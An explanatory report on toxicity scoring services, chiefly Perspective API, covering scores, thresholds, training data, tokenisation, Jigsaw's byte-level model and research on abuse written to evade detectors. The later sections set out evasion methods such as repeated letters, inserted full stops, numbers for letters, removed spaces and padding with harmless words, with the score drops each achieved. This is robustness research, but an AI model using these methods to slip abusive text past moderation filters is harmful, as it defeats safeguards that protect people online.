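# Toxicity detection services and abusive text written to evade them

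## What toxicity scoring services do

A toxicity scoring service is software that takes a piece of text and returns a number for how likely readers are to find it abusive. News sites, forums and gaming platforms use these services because they receive more comments than their staff can read, and researchers use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and will switch off on 31 December 2026. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

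People have long written online insults in ways that readers understand but software misses, such as "stuppid" for "stupid". How much this matters depends on what a toxicity score means and how a website uses it.

### One comment, from submission to decision

Suppose someone posts the comment "You are an idiot" under a newspaper article. The newspaper's software sends the text to Perspective, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each "attribute" the newspaper asked about, such as toxicity. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews, documentation and public code to piece together how the service works. They describe each score as the estimated probability that a reader will see the attribute in the comment. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, says that "You are an idiot" may score 0.8 for toxicity, and takes this to mean that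 eight in ten people would find it toxic. That interpretation is too simple, as a calculation later in this report will show.

The software scores only the words. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service isn't told who is speaking, who the target is or what came before, so a joke between friends and an attack by a stranger get the same score if the wording is the same. The paper also reports that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the published documentation omits. The score arrives in about a tenth of a second, quick enough for the newspaper to hold the comment until then.

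The newspaper's developers then pick a threshold, the score above which their site treats a comment as toxic, and decide what happens to comments on either side of it. Perspective itself doesn't delete comments. A site can have several thresholds. The plugin that connected Perspective to the forum software Discourse let administrators set thresholds for warning an author before posting and for flagging a post to moderators, according to the plugin's support thread on Discourse. If the newspaper flags everything above 0.7, "You are an idiot" goes to a moderator, but with a threshold of 0.9 the comment appears under the article immediately.

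### What counts as toxic

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the sort likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Toxicity is the main attribute. Five others accompany it:

- severe toxicity, for the very toxic end of the range
- insult
- threat
- identity attack, for hostility towards someone because of a group they belong to
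- profanity, for swearing and obscene words

Perspective also scores text for sexually explicit content. A separate family of its models, built on the New York Times's moderation records, scores attributes such as "incoherent" and "likely to reject".

A text can score high on one attribute and low on another. Jigsaw slides on the website of the conference Data Council show one set of scores with 0.9 for toxicity, 0.4 for both insult and profanity, and 0.1 for threat. Nobody outside Jigsaw can say exactly how the narrower attributes relate to overall toxicity. In a 2026 paper, Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for giving each attribute a one-sentence definition and never saying whether the list of attributes is complete.

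The same paper raises two more serious objections to the definition. The first is that Jigsaw's public wording requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, while the instructions for the raters whose judgments trained the models accepted either. The second is that toxic comments do not reliably drive people away. The paper cites an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. A toxicity score is therefore best understood as a guess at whether raters would call a text rude, and it is weak evidence about whether anyone will leave.

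Toxicity is also different from hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. An insult like "You are an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech. A rudeness detector may miss hate speech that is calm and polite, such as an argument that some ethnic group deserves fewer rights. The identity attack score is closer to a measure of hate speech than the toxicity score, and some researchers use it as a stand-in while acknowledging that the match is inexact. Others, according to Hartmann and colleagues, use the general toxicity score to draw conclusions about hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that it measures something else.

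### What websites and researchers do with a score

The most cautious use is to rank comments for human moderators. The New York Times built a tool, Moderator, that uses Perspective's scores to identify which comments its staff should review first and which are likely to be approved. Moderators can drag a slider to select every comment below a chosen score and approve them all at once. In a press release, Jigsaw (2021) quoted the newspaper's community editor as saying that the tool had let the Times open about a third more articles to comments. In the same release, Jigsaw reported that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, cut its human moderation by 60 percent. The release gives no method for these figures, which come from Jigsaw and its customers.

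A site can instead act on the score without human review. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial services, describes a middle course in which software decides the clear cases and people review only the comments near the threshold. It adds that blogs with little money or staff may delete every comment that scores above a set threshold. Rather than delete a post, a platform can also hold it temporarily, put it behind an age barrier or stop recommending it.

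Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, explained on its website that "the models make too many errors". It suggested using scores to help moderators choose what to review, or to help readers and authors. However, Jigsaw's 2021 press release presents the gaming platform FACEIT as a success, and FACEIT used the toxicity score to issue warnings and bans in real time. A human moderator became involved only if the player appealed.

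Scores can also go to readers and authors. Jigsaw's browser plugin Tune gave readers a dial for how much toxicity they wanted to see on sites such as YouTube and Reddit, and hid the rest on their own screens. El País and the commenting platform Coral warn an author before a comment goes up, which gives the author a chance to reword it. (It also gives the author a chance to find a wording that the software lets through.)

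Researchers and AI companies also use toxicity scoring services. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier, 61 used it to grade the output of language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter the text on which such models train. The other 18 were general critiques. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that used Perspective to check their models' output or to cut harmful training data. A moderator who misjudges a comment harms one person, but errors in research distort published results. If a researcher counts toxic posts with a tool that misses altered spellings, the total is too low, and a community that alters its spelling more than others looks more polite than it is.

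### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A service can miss abuse that scores below its threshold, which is a false negative, or flag an acceptable comment that scores above it, which is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more acceptable comments, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless every toxic comment scores higher than every acceptable one, which no real service achieves.

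The choice of cutoff can change a research finding as well as a moderator's workload. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, ran Perspective on 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets scoring above 0.8 and ten above 0.7. Using the lower cutoff would therefore multiply his measured abuse by five and change when in the campaign it appeared to occur. The choice mattered much less for Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets.

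Because results depend so heavily on the threshold, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't use one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-toxic comments score 0.6 and 0.1. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. On a sample of 1,000 of the election tweets, Perspective's AUC was 0.899.

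That ranking is good, but it gives a website little indication of what share of the comments in its moderation queue will be abusive, because that share also depends on how much abuse the site gets.

### A worked example: 10,000 comments

In a hypothetical example, a news site receives 10,000 comments in a day, and 500 of them are toxic. At the site's chosen threshold, the service misses 20 percent of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5 percent of the acceptable ones.

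| | Toxic | Acceptable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

More than half of the 875 comments in the moderators' queue are acceptable, but the queue still saves a lot of work. At half a minute per comment, it takes a little over seven hours to read, while all of the day's comments would take 83. If the site had automatically deleted every comment above the threshold, it would have removed more acceptable comments than toxic ones.

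Meanwhile, 100 toxic comments are live on the site, and moderators who work only from the queue never see them. If 50 of the writers whose insults the service caught learn spellings it misses, the number of live toxic comments rises to 150, but the queue gets shorter, which looks like an improvement to those moderators.

The same service, with the same error rates, would flag 4,000 toxic comments and 250 acceptable ones in a test set containing 5,000 of each. Of the comments it flagged, 94 percent would be toxic, compared with 46 percent on the news site.

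This matters for reading a Perspective score because Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, as Hartmann and colleagues report from the company's technical documentation. Suppose a score of 0.8 is exactly right for that dataset, so that among comments with this score, four are toxic for every one that is acceptable. The dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds, so a toxic comment must be four times as likely as an acceptable one to get this score. On the news site, acceptable comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1. The odds that a comment scoring 0.8 is toxic are therefore 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17 percent. In general, if s is the score and b is the share of comments on the site that are toxic, the probability is

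s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b)).

If a tenth of the comments were toxic, a score of 0.8 would mean about 31 percent. (This assumes that the toxic comments on the site resemble the toxic comments in Jigsaw's dataset, and likewise for the acceptable ones. Real sites will depart from that.)

Vidgen and colleagues had five trained annotators apply Jigsaw's definition of toxicity to a sample of 1,000 election tweets, spread evenly across the range of Perspective scores. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had roughly a 0.2 probability of being toxic by majority vote. Each annotator's individual judgments also gave lower probabilities than Perspective's scores. The rarity of abuse may not entirely explain the mismatch, since people differ enormously in what they call toxic. The most lenient annotator found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and the strictest found 103. Whatever the cause, the documentation's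 "eight people in ten" did not hold for British political tweets. Tweets with higher scores were still more likely to be toxic, so the scores are good enough for sorting a queue, but not for estimating how much abuse there is by adding them up.

### From launch to closure

Jigsaw began in 2010 as a Google think tank called Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw researchers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The argument for the project was that harassment makes people give up on conversations, and that human moderators are the best remedy but cannot keep up with the volume.

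The service went public on 23 February 2017, in English only. Within a day, MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) listed some odd results. "Trolls are stupid" scored 96 percent and a friendly sentence with one swear word scored 94, while a numerical code that neo-Nazis use scored 5. The reviewer concluded that the system had learned words and phrases but not their meanings. Jigsaw has replaced its models more than once since then, so the scores are out of date, but the same criticism appears repeatedly in later research.

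Publishers adopted Perspective anyway. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, and announced in June 2017 that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year, as OODA Loop recounts. Le Monde and El País became partners. Coral, which the American publisher Vox Media bought in 2019, brought Perspective to many smaller newsrooms and to large ones such as the Washington Post. By February 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, and it eventually covered 18 languages. It was free for anyone Jigsaw accepted as a user, which was surely part of its appeal. Hartmann and colleagues also credit its speed, Google's name and documentation that few commercial rivals matched. Its wide use later became another advantage, because new results were easy to compare with old ones.

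In 2021 Rieder and Skop asked, "What if Google decides to stop the project altogether?", and Google has since decided to do so. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and a company mission that is moving to new challenges. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. As of early December, the service was still due to end on 31 December. Jigsaw is not offering users direct help in moving to an alternative.

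Publishers can switch suppliers. The main commercial alternatives are OpenAI's free moderation service and paid services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud division. A site can also ask a large language model to apply a written policy. Researchers have a harder problem, because they can't check old results once Perspective is gone. Those results were already unstable. When Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, 49 percent fewer prompts scored above the toxicity threshold. To allow some comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to publish the models and its instructions to raters.

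### Kinds of evasive writing

People will keep writing abusive text to evade filters after one service closes, and any replacement will receive the same kinds of writing. These kinds are easy to confuse, and a result about one may not apply to another.

A human-written variant is an altered form of a word, such as "stuppid", that people have used online and that readers still understand. Using these variants is a form of obfuscation, which means altering the surface of a text so that people can read it but software may be unable to.

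A typing error can look the same as a deliberate misspelling. Someone who types "stupdi" in a hurry is not trying to hide anything, but a single comment rarely reveals the writer's intention. A researcher who collects odd spellings from a comment section will therefore pick up some typing errors along with the deliberate misspellings. The service has to cope with the spelling either way, but the distinction matters a good deal to anyone who wants to claim that users are evading a filter.

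Machine-generated variants come from a program's rules. A rule that swaps neighbouring letters might turn "stupid" into "sutpid", whether or not anyone has ever written it that way. Programs can produce millions of these variants, which makes them convenient for testing. But a service may do badly on variants that no user would type, or do well on them and still miss the spellings that users prefer.

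Coded language changes what a term means without changing its spelling. If the regulars on a forum agree to write "potato" when they mean "idiot", they will read "what a potato" as an insult, but everyone else, including software, will treat it as a remark about vegetables. The neo-Nazi number that scored 5 percent in 2017 worked this way. Outsiders can usually read a misspelling like "stuppid" at a glance, but they can't work out a coded term from its spelling.

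Implicit abuse conveys an insult through what a sentence implies, without disguising any words. "I'd explain it to you, but I left my crayons at home" calls someone stupid using only ordinary words in their ordinary senses. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues describes the hateful form, which relies on stereotypes, sarcasm, irony or metaphor in place of slurs. A program that restores standard spelling before scoring could in principle turn "stuppid" back into "stupid", but it would not change the crayons sentence, which is already spelled correctly.

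## How a scoring model is built, and why spelling changes the score

Perspective's toxicity score comes from a machine-learning model, a program that derives its own rules from examples. The model learned that "idiot" is rude from comments that human readers had marked as toxic. Those readers would presumably mark "You are an idiiot" as toxic too, since they can tell what the writer meant, but the model's score depends on the comments it trained on and how it divides text into units.

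### Collecting the comments

The first large collection came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) extracted 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015 for *Ex Machina*, a joint project of Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. They studied personal attacks rather than toxicity, but Jigsaw built its toxicity ratings in much the same way.

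Abuse was too rare for a random sample to provide enough examples. Of 37,611 comments drawn at random, 0.9 percent were attacks, or roughly 340. The researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. About 17 percent of those were attacks. In the combined set of 115,737 comments, the share was 11.7 percent, thirteen times the rate in the random sample. This kind of enrichment is needed to train a model on enough varieties of insult, but it makes the training data unrepresentative of ordinary comments on the site.

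Two later collections cover toxicity itself. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 Wikipedia comments rated by 5,000 crowd workers, and about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million rated forum comments, 8 percent of them toxic. The New York Times archive went into the separate family of models mentioned earlier, and Le Monde and El País supplied at least some of the data for languages other than English. Rieder and Skop suspect that the models for those languages had less data to learn from and may therefore be less accurate.

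The third source is Perspective's own traffic. The service stores the comments that websites send it unless the website turns storage off with the "doNotStore" setting. According to Google's technical description, the API also lets users submit corrections to scores they think are wrong. Traffic is the source most likely to contain the spellings that people currently use to get past filters, because it comes from sites that run one. But a person has to label a stored comment before the model can learn from it that "idiiot" is an insult.

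Outsiders can't check how many such spellings the training data contains. Conversation AI says the public datasets leave out some of the comments used to train the models, because some contributors don't want their data released. It also warns that the service will be "unable to detect patterns of toxicity it has not seen before", which fairly describes the problem with new spellings.

### From ratings to a target

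Jigsaw paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower to rate the comments. For toxicity they chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". They also answered yes-or-no questions about narrower attributes such as insults and threats. At least ten people rated each comment in the main English data, and they rated it without the conversation around it. (The severe toxicity model learns from the same ratings, but its target is the "very toxic" end.)

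The raters' instructions defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues objected to the "or", since the public definition requires both conditions. For example, "That's a stupid argument" is rude, but most people would argue back rather than leave, so it meets the raters' definition but arguably not the public one.

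The word "otherwise" could also imply that rudeness matters because it drives people away, but I doubt that many raters read it so closely. Someone looking at an isolated comment can judge whether it is rude, but can only guess who would leave. Conversation AI's website also uses either/or wording, describing the score as a measure of similarity to comments that people called toxic "or likely to make them leave".

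Raters often disagree. Wulczyn and colleagues screened theirs with ten test questions, mixed more into the work, and removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70 percent. The raters' agreement on personal attacks was still only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

When raters disagree about a comment, the model's training target can be either the majority view or the share of raters who call the comment an attack. If seven out of ten raters call it an attack, the target is 1 under the first method and 0.7 under the second. Majority labels lose information, because a comment that six raters object to gets the same target as one that all ten object to.

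Wulczyn and colleagues tried both. In their best model, using shares raised the AUC from 0.959 to 0.966. It also raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the share of raters who saw an attack from 0.59 to 0.68. The higher correlation is unsurprising, since only one of the two models had learned from shares. The higher AUC is more interesting because it shows that training on how divided the raters were also helped the model predict the majority's judgment.

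A model trained on the share of raters who called each comment toxic estimates that share for new comments, which is presumably why a score of 0.8 is read as "eight people in ten." That reading treats every rater's vote as equally informative. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw thought weighting raters by expertise or background could improve accuracy, but left this to future work.

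### Training and normalisation

Training is a long series of small corrections. The model predicts a score for a comment, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the target. If the target is y and the prediction is p, the usual loss is

−[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)].

For a comment with a target of 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.76, a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a prediction of 0.7 gives 0.61, the lowest possible loss for that target. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average loss across all the comments.

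Researchers keep some labelled comments out of training to check that what the model has learned applies to other comments. Wulczyn and colleagues used three-fifths of theirs to train the model, one-fifth to choose between versions of it and one-fifth for a final test. Such a test checks performance on new comments of the same kind, but gives much less assurance about a spelling that becomes popular a year later.

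Perspective then normalises the model's output against the half-toxic dataset described in the previous section. A comment's published score is therefore a different quantity from the share of raters who marked it toxic, even though both run from 0 to 1.

Normalisation doesn't cause the problem with spelling and is unlikely to fix it, because it usually keeps comments in the same order. If "You are an idiiot" gets a lower raw output than "You are an idiot", it will usually get a lower final score too.

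### "Idiot" and "idiiot" in different units

Before a model can score a comment, software must split the text into units, a step called tokenisation. The choice of unit determines how much of "idiot" stays intact when someone adds a letter.

The simplest unit for a model to use is the whole word. Suppose a model has a weight for every word in its vocabulary. It starts at −3, adds the weights of the words in a comment to get a total z, and converts z to a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). If "You are an idiot" contains one word with a weight of 4, "idiot", and the other words have a weight of 0, the total is 1 and the score is 0.73. (The starting total and weights are invented.) If "idiiot" isn't in the vocabulary, using that spelling instead adds nothing, so the total stays at −3 and the score falls to 0.05.

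Scores from real models don't usually fall that far. "You are an" often comes before an insult, so a model would give those words some weight too. According to Rieder and Skop, the production version of Perspective that they studied in 2021 represented each word by a list of numbers from GloVe, a public set of word representations in which words with similar uses have similar lists. A common enough misspelling can have its own entry in a vocabulary like this, and its list should resemble that of the correct spelling because people use the two in the same places. A whole-word model may therefore handle a common misspelling well but fail to recognize a rare one.

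Most language models built since the late 2010s use word pieces instead. Their vocabulary contains whole common words and fragments that software can combine to form other words. A small made-up vocabulary, for example, might contain "idiot", "id", "ii", "ot" and the single letters. A common method starts at the left and repeatedly takes the longest piece that fits. With this vocabulary, it keeps "idiot" whole but splits "idiiot" into "id", "ii" and "ot".

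The misspelling "idiiot" keeps all the letters of "idiot" in order, but it is split into "id", "ii" and "ot", so the model can't use what it learned about the piece "idiot". "Id" and "ot" also appear in many harmless words. With enough examples, the model can still learn that these three pieces in a row make an insult. But doubling the "o" instead of the "i" gives "id", "io" and "ot", a different sequence that it has to learn as well.

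How a real vocabulary would split the word depends on which pieces it contains. One that Jigsaw made for comparison in 2022 had 200,000 pieces drawn from online comments, so it may well have included some common misspellings as single pieces.

In early research for Perspective, Wulczyn and colleagues also tried overlapping runs of one to five characters. "Idiot" contains 14 different runs, ignoring the spaces around it, and 10 of them also occur in "idiiot". Those 10 are weak evidence of an insult because they are short, and runs such as "id" and "iot" also occur in "idea" and "patriot". The four that disappear are "dio", "idio", "diot" and "idiot" itself, and the longer ones are the strongest evidence of the insult.

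Character runs nevertheless beat whole words in every comparison that Wulczyn and colleagues made. The simpler of their two kinds of model, trained on majority labels, had an AUC of 0.962 with characters and 0.946 with words. The gap was smaller for the more complex kind, trained on shares, which had 0.966 with characters and 0.962 with words. The researchers suspected that characters did better because they work better for variant spellings, which are common in swear words. That is plausible, but the comparisons used all kinds of comments and didn't isolate the misspelled ones.

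The last option is to give the model raw bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for web text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, while an accented letter, a Chinese character or an emoji takes several. A byte vocabulary can represent any word, because all text is stored as bytes.

| Unit | "idiot" | "idiiot" | Evidence of the insult that survives |
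| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole word | idiot | unknown word | Only the rest of the sentence |
| Word piece (made-up vocabulary) | idiot | id, ii, ot | All the letters, but not the piece "idiot" |
| Runs of 1 to 5 characters | 14 different runs | 10 of the 14 remain | Mostly short, ambiguous runs |
| Raw byte | 105 100 105 111 116 | 105 100 105 105 111 116 | All five bytes in order, plus an extra 105 |

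Bytes preserve the most information about spelling, but a single byte means almost nothing on its own. Byte 105, for example, is just the letter "i". A byte-level model has to learn from scratch which sequences form words, which words are insults, and which misspellings still count as the same word. It may therefore still fail to recognise "idiiot" as "idiot", even though it receives every letter.

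### The byte-level model of 2022

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this kind from Jigsaw and Google Research, called UTC, for Unified Toxic Content Classification. UTC uses Charformer, which learns how to group bytes during training and so doesn't need a fixed vocabulary. The paper's stated reasons for this choice include misspellings, emojis and comments that mix languages, all of which are hard to handle with a fixed vocabulary.

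The model first replaces each byte with a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 512 numbers in the standard version. A filter then blends each position with its neighbours, and the model divides the text into blocks four separate times, using blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. If we ignore the marker the software puts before each comment, the blocks at the end of the two sentences would be as follows (␣ is a space).

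| Block size | "You are an idiot" ends with | "You are an idiiot" ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 byte | i, d, i, o, t | i, d, i, i, o, t |
| 2 bytes | ␣i, di, ot | ␣i, di, io, t |
| 3 bytes | n␣i, dio, t | n␣i, dii, ot |
| 4 bytes | an␣i, diot | an␣i, diio, t |

The four-byte block "diot" is strong evidence of an insult, and one extra letter breaks it up, though smaller blocks are less affected. Block boundaries are counted from the start of the text, so an added letter also shifts every boundary after it. The blending step reduces the damage because it gives each position some information about its neighbours before the model forms blocks.

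Next, the model pools the embeddings in each block into a single list of numbers and gives the block a score. Every position in the text belongs to four candidate blocks, one of each size, so it has four scores. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the scores at some position were 0, 1, 2 and 1, the weights would be about 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20, so the three-byte block would get a little over half the weight.

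The new representation of position i is the weighted sum of its four blocks:

X̂(i) = P(1,i) × X(1,i) + P(2,i) × X(2,i) + P(3,i) × X(3,i) + P(4,i) × X(4,i).

Here X(b,i) is the list of numbers for the block of size b that contains position i, and P(b,i) is that block's weight. The model learns the scoring rule during training, so the weights can favour longer blocks where those are informative and single bytes where those are. A conventional tokeniser either cuts the text at a given point or doesn't, and its cuts stay the same once its vocabulary is built.

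The model then averages neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence, so a 16-byte comment becomes eight lists of numbers. This speeds up the next stage, a transformer, which is the type of neural network behind most modern language models. A transformer compares every position with every other, so halving the number of positions cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter. The standard version has 24 transformer layers, which let "You are an" affect how the model treats the text that follows.

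A final component, the regression head, converts the transformer's output at the first position to a number between 0 and 1. It can produce several numbers at once, one for toxicity and others for narrower attributes such as obscenity.

Lees and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they removed stretches of text averaging 20 bytes and had the model fill the gaps, which required no labeling. Half of the text came from a large multilingual collection of web pages and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, including past Perspective traffic. This stage could help the model handle altered spellings, because filling gaps in real comments may teach it that "idiiot" and "idiot" appear in the same contexts.

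The second stage used 38 million records that human annotators had rated for toxicity. The records came from Perspective's live traffic and from translations of it, and most were in English. For this stage the researchers replaced the part of the model that generates text with the regression head, which reduced the standard version to about 102 million parameters and made training faster. They also built a larger version with 268 million parameters.

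The new byte-level design made little difference on ordinary English comments. The existing Perspective model had an AUC of 0.974 on a test set from production traffic, and both versions of the byte-level model scored 0.977. The word-piece model with the 200,000-piece vocabulary scored higher, at 0.982. But the larger byte-level model averaged 0.919 over twelve languages, while the word-piece model averaged only 0.840. The byte-level design also held up better than its rivals on artificially altered English, which a later section on countermeasures examines.

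### Which languages got the new model

Jigsaw launched the larger version on 9 December 2021 for ten languages that Perspective hadn't previously supported: Arabic, simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish (Hindi and English mixed, in Latin letters), Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, which Perspective already supported, stayed on older models. The paper is inconsistent about Russian, which an appendix lists among the languages already using the new model.

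Users could score English comments with the byte-level model only by requesting a separate attribute called TOXICITY_EXPERIMENTAL. Anyone who requested the ordinary TOXICITY score for an English comment in early 2022 was still using an older model.

It is unclear whether that ordinary English score ever moved to the new model. Lees and colleagues said they planned to move the remaining languages over time. Jigsaw says on its research page that Perspective uses the Charformer model, but doesn't specify for which languages. Hartmann and colleagues associate all 18 of Perspective's languages with the 38 million training records, which would fit a completed move. But their source is the 2022 paper, and its training data already included languages that hadn't switched.

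Scores collected after the launch don't settle the matter either. For *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues ran tweets from eleven European countries through Perspective in September 2022. Among tweets from German-speaking countries, a handful of exact scores kept recurring, and the ten most common made up more than a tenth of the total. Scores from the other countries formed a smooth curve, including those from the Netherlands and Poland, whose languages had the new model from the start, and from France, Italy and Spain, whose languages had not. The German pattern therefore doesn't separate old models from new ones. Nogara and colleagues refer to Perspective's "multilingual model", but as outsiders they couldn't see which model produced a given score.

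There were practical reasons to leave English until last. At the time of the paper, the ten new languages together generated about 15 requests a second. Perspective's total traffic in early 2021 averaged nearly 5,800 a second, and a significant share of it was in English. The larger model typically took about 200 milliseconds to return a score. The researchers hoped to switch to the smaller version, which had taken 45 milliseconds at 1,000 requests a second on a single specialised chip. Jigsaw may not have been in a hurry, with so little to gain on ordinary English comments. But that is a guess about motive, and the company had almost five years after the launch to make the change.

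The uncertainty limits what one can conclude from tests of altered English spellings. Any test of the ordinary English score before December 2021 measured one of the older models, so its failures are not evidence of how well byte-level models handle "idiiot". A later test could have measured either an older model or a byte-level one. To be sure of testing the byte-level model in English, a researcher had to request the experimental attribute while it ran on that model.

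## Test cases written by researchers

A test case is a short text with a known right answer. A researcher sends it to a service and compares the score with that answer. Some researchers start from a sentence that the service already scores correctly and alter it. Others write hundreds of new sentences, grouped into sets that each test one ability, such as recognising a misspelled insult. Neither method needs access to the model. Outsiders ran the first such test the day after Perspective launched.

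### The first altered insults

Perspective's website had a demonstration page where anyone could type a sentence and see its score. The page offered sample comments about climate change, Brexit and the American election. For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered the insulting words in nine of these samples and entered the altered comments on the page on 24 February 2017. Some alterations repeated a letter or swapped two. Others put a full stop inside a word or spaces between its letters.

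The nine original sentences scored between 79 and 91 percent for toxicity, with an average of 85, and the altered ones scored between 2 and 20 percent, with an average of 14. A comment about climate change that ended "If you think differently you're an idiot" fell from 84 percent to 20 when "idiot" was spelled "idiiot". "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" fell from 80 percent to 13 when "moron" had a full stop in the middle.

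The published table shows nine failures out of nine because it includes only the changes that worked. In the researchers' set-up, someone keeps trying changes until the score drops, so the table doesn't measure how often a change succeeds. The researchers also say, without giving figures, that Perspective was "somewhat robust" to toxic words with random alterations. Many misspellings may therefore have made little difference to the score even in 2017.

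A change that lowered the score of one sentence usually lowered the scores of others too. This suggests that the drop depended mainly on the altered word rather than the sentence around it. The whole-word model in the previous section would behave this way, although scores alone can't show which units Perspective was using.

### Adding "not"

Hosseini and colleagues then inserted "not" before the insults in the same nine sentences, which should have made them much less offensive. The negated sentences still scored between 65 and 84 percent, about nine points below the originals on average. The score fell from 89 percent for "It's stupid and wrong" to 83 percent for "It's not stupid and wrong". In the climate sentence, adding "not" lowered the score by 11 points, compared with 64 points for adding an extra letter to "idiot".

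Some of the nine are unconvincing as harmless comments. "Will not screw you trump supporters" is barely grammatical, and "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated" is ambiguous. But "It's not stupid and wrong" is clear enough, and a toxicity score of 83 percent is too high for it.

The weakness lasted. When Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, scored the negated climate sentence again, it got 0.80, slightly more than in 2017. They also had software insert "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments from Jigsaw's public data. Perspective gave only 0.3 percent of the results a score below 0.5, or two or three comments in all. (The paper appeared in February 2026, but its web references date from April 2022, so the tests may be several years older than the paper.)

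That 0.3 percent exaggerates the failure, because Perspective was probably right to rate some of the negated comments as toxic. One comment in the set is a crude order followed by an insult, and putting "not" before each rude word garbles it without making it polite. Alexiou and Mertoguno counted every negated comment as non-toxic and don't report asking anyone to read them.

### Seven detectors and six kinds of change

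Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, moved from hand-picked sentences to whole test sets. They rebuilt seven detectors of hate speech or personal attacks from earlier research. Two used character sequences and came from Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia project. The other five used words and were trained on tweets.

The researchers altered every hateful text in each test set in six ways. Two changed the letters inside words, by swapping them or replacing them with similar-looking numbers, and two changed the spaces between words. The last two kept the original text and added unrelated words after it, taken either from a list of common English words or from the harmless texts in the detector's training data.

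They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a detector that catches nothing gets 0. The table gives the results for one character-based detector and one word-based neural network.

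| Change to the hateful texts | Character-based detector | Word-based detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Words from harmless texts added | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Removing the spaces reduced the scores of all five word-based detectors to 0.01 or less. Without spaces, an entire comment becomes a single word that was not in the detector's training data. The character-based detectors could still find most of the letter sequences they had learned.

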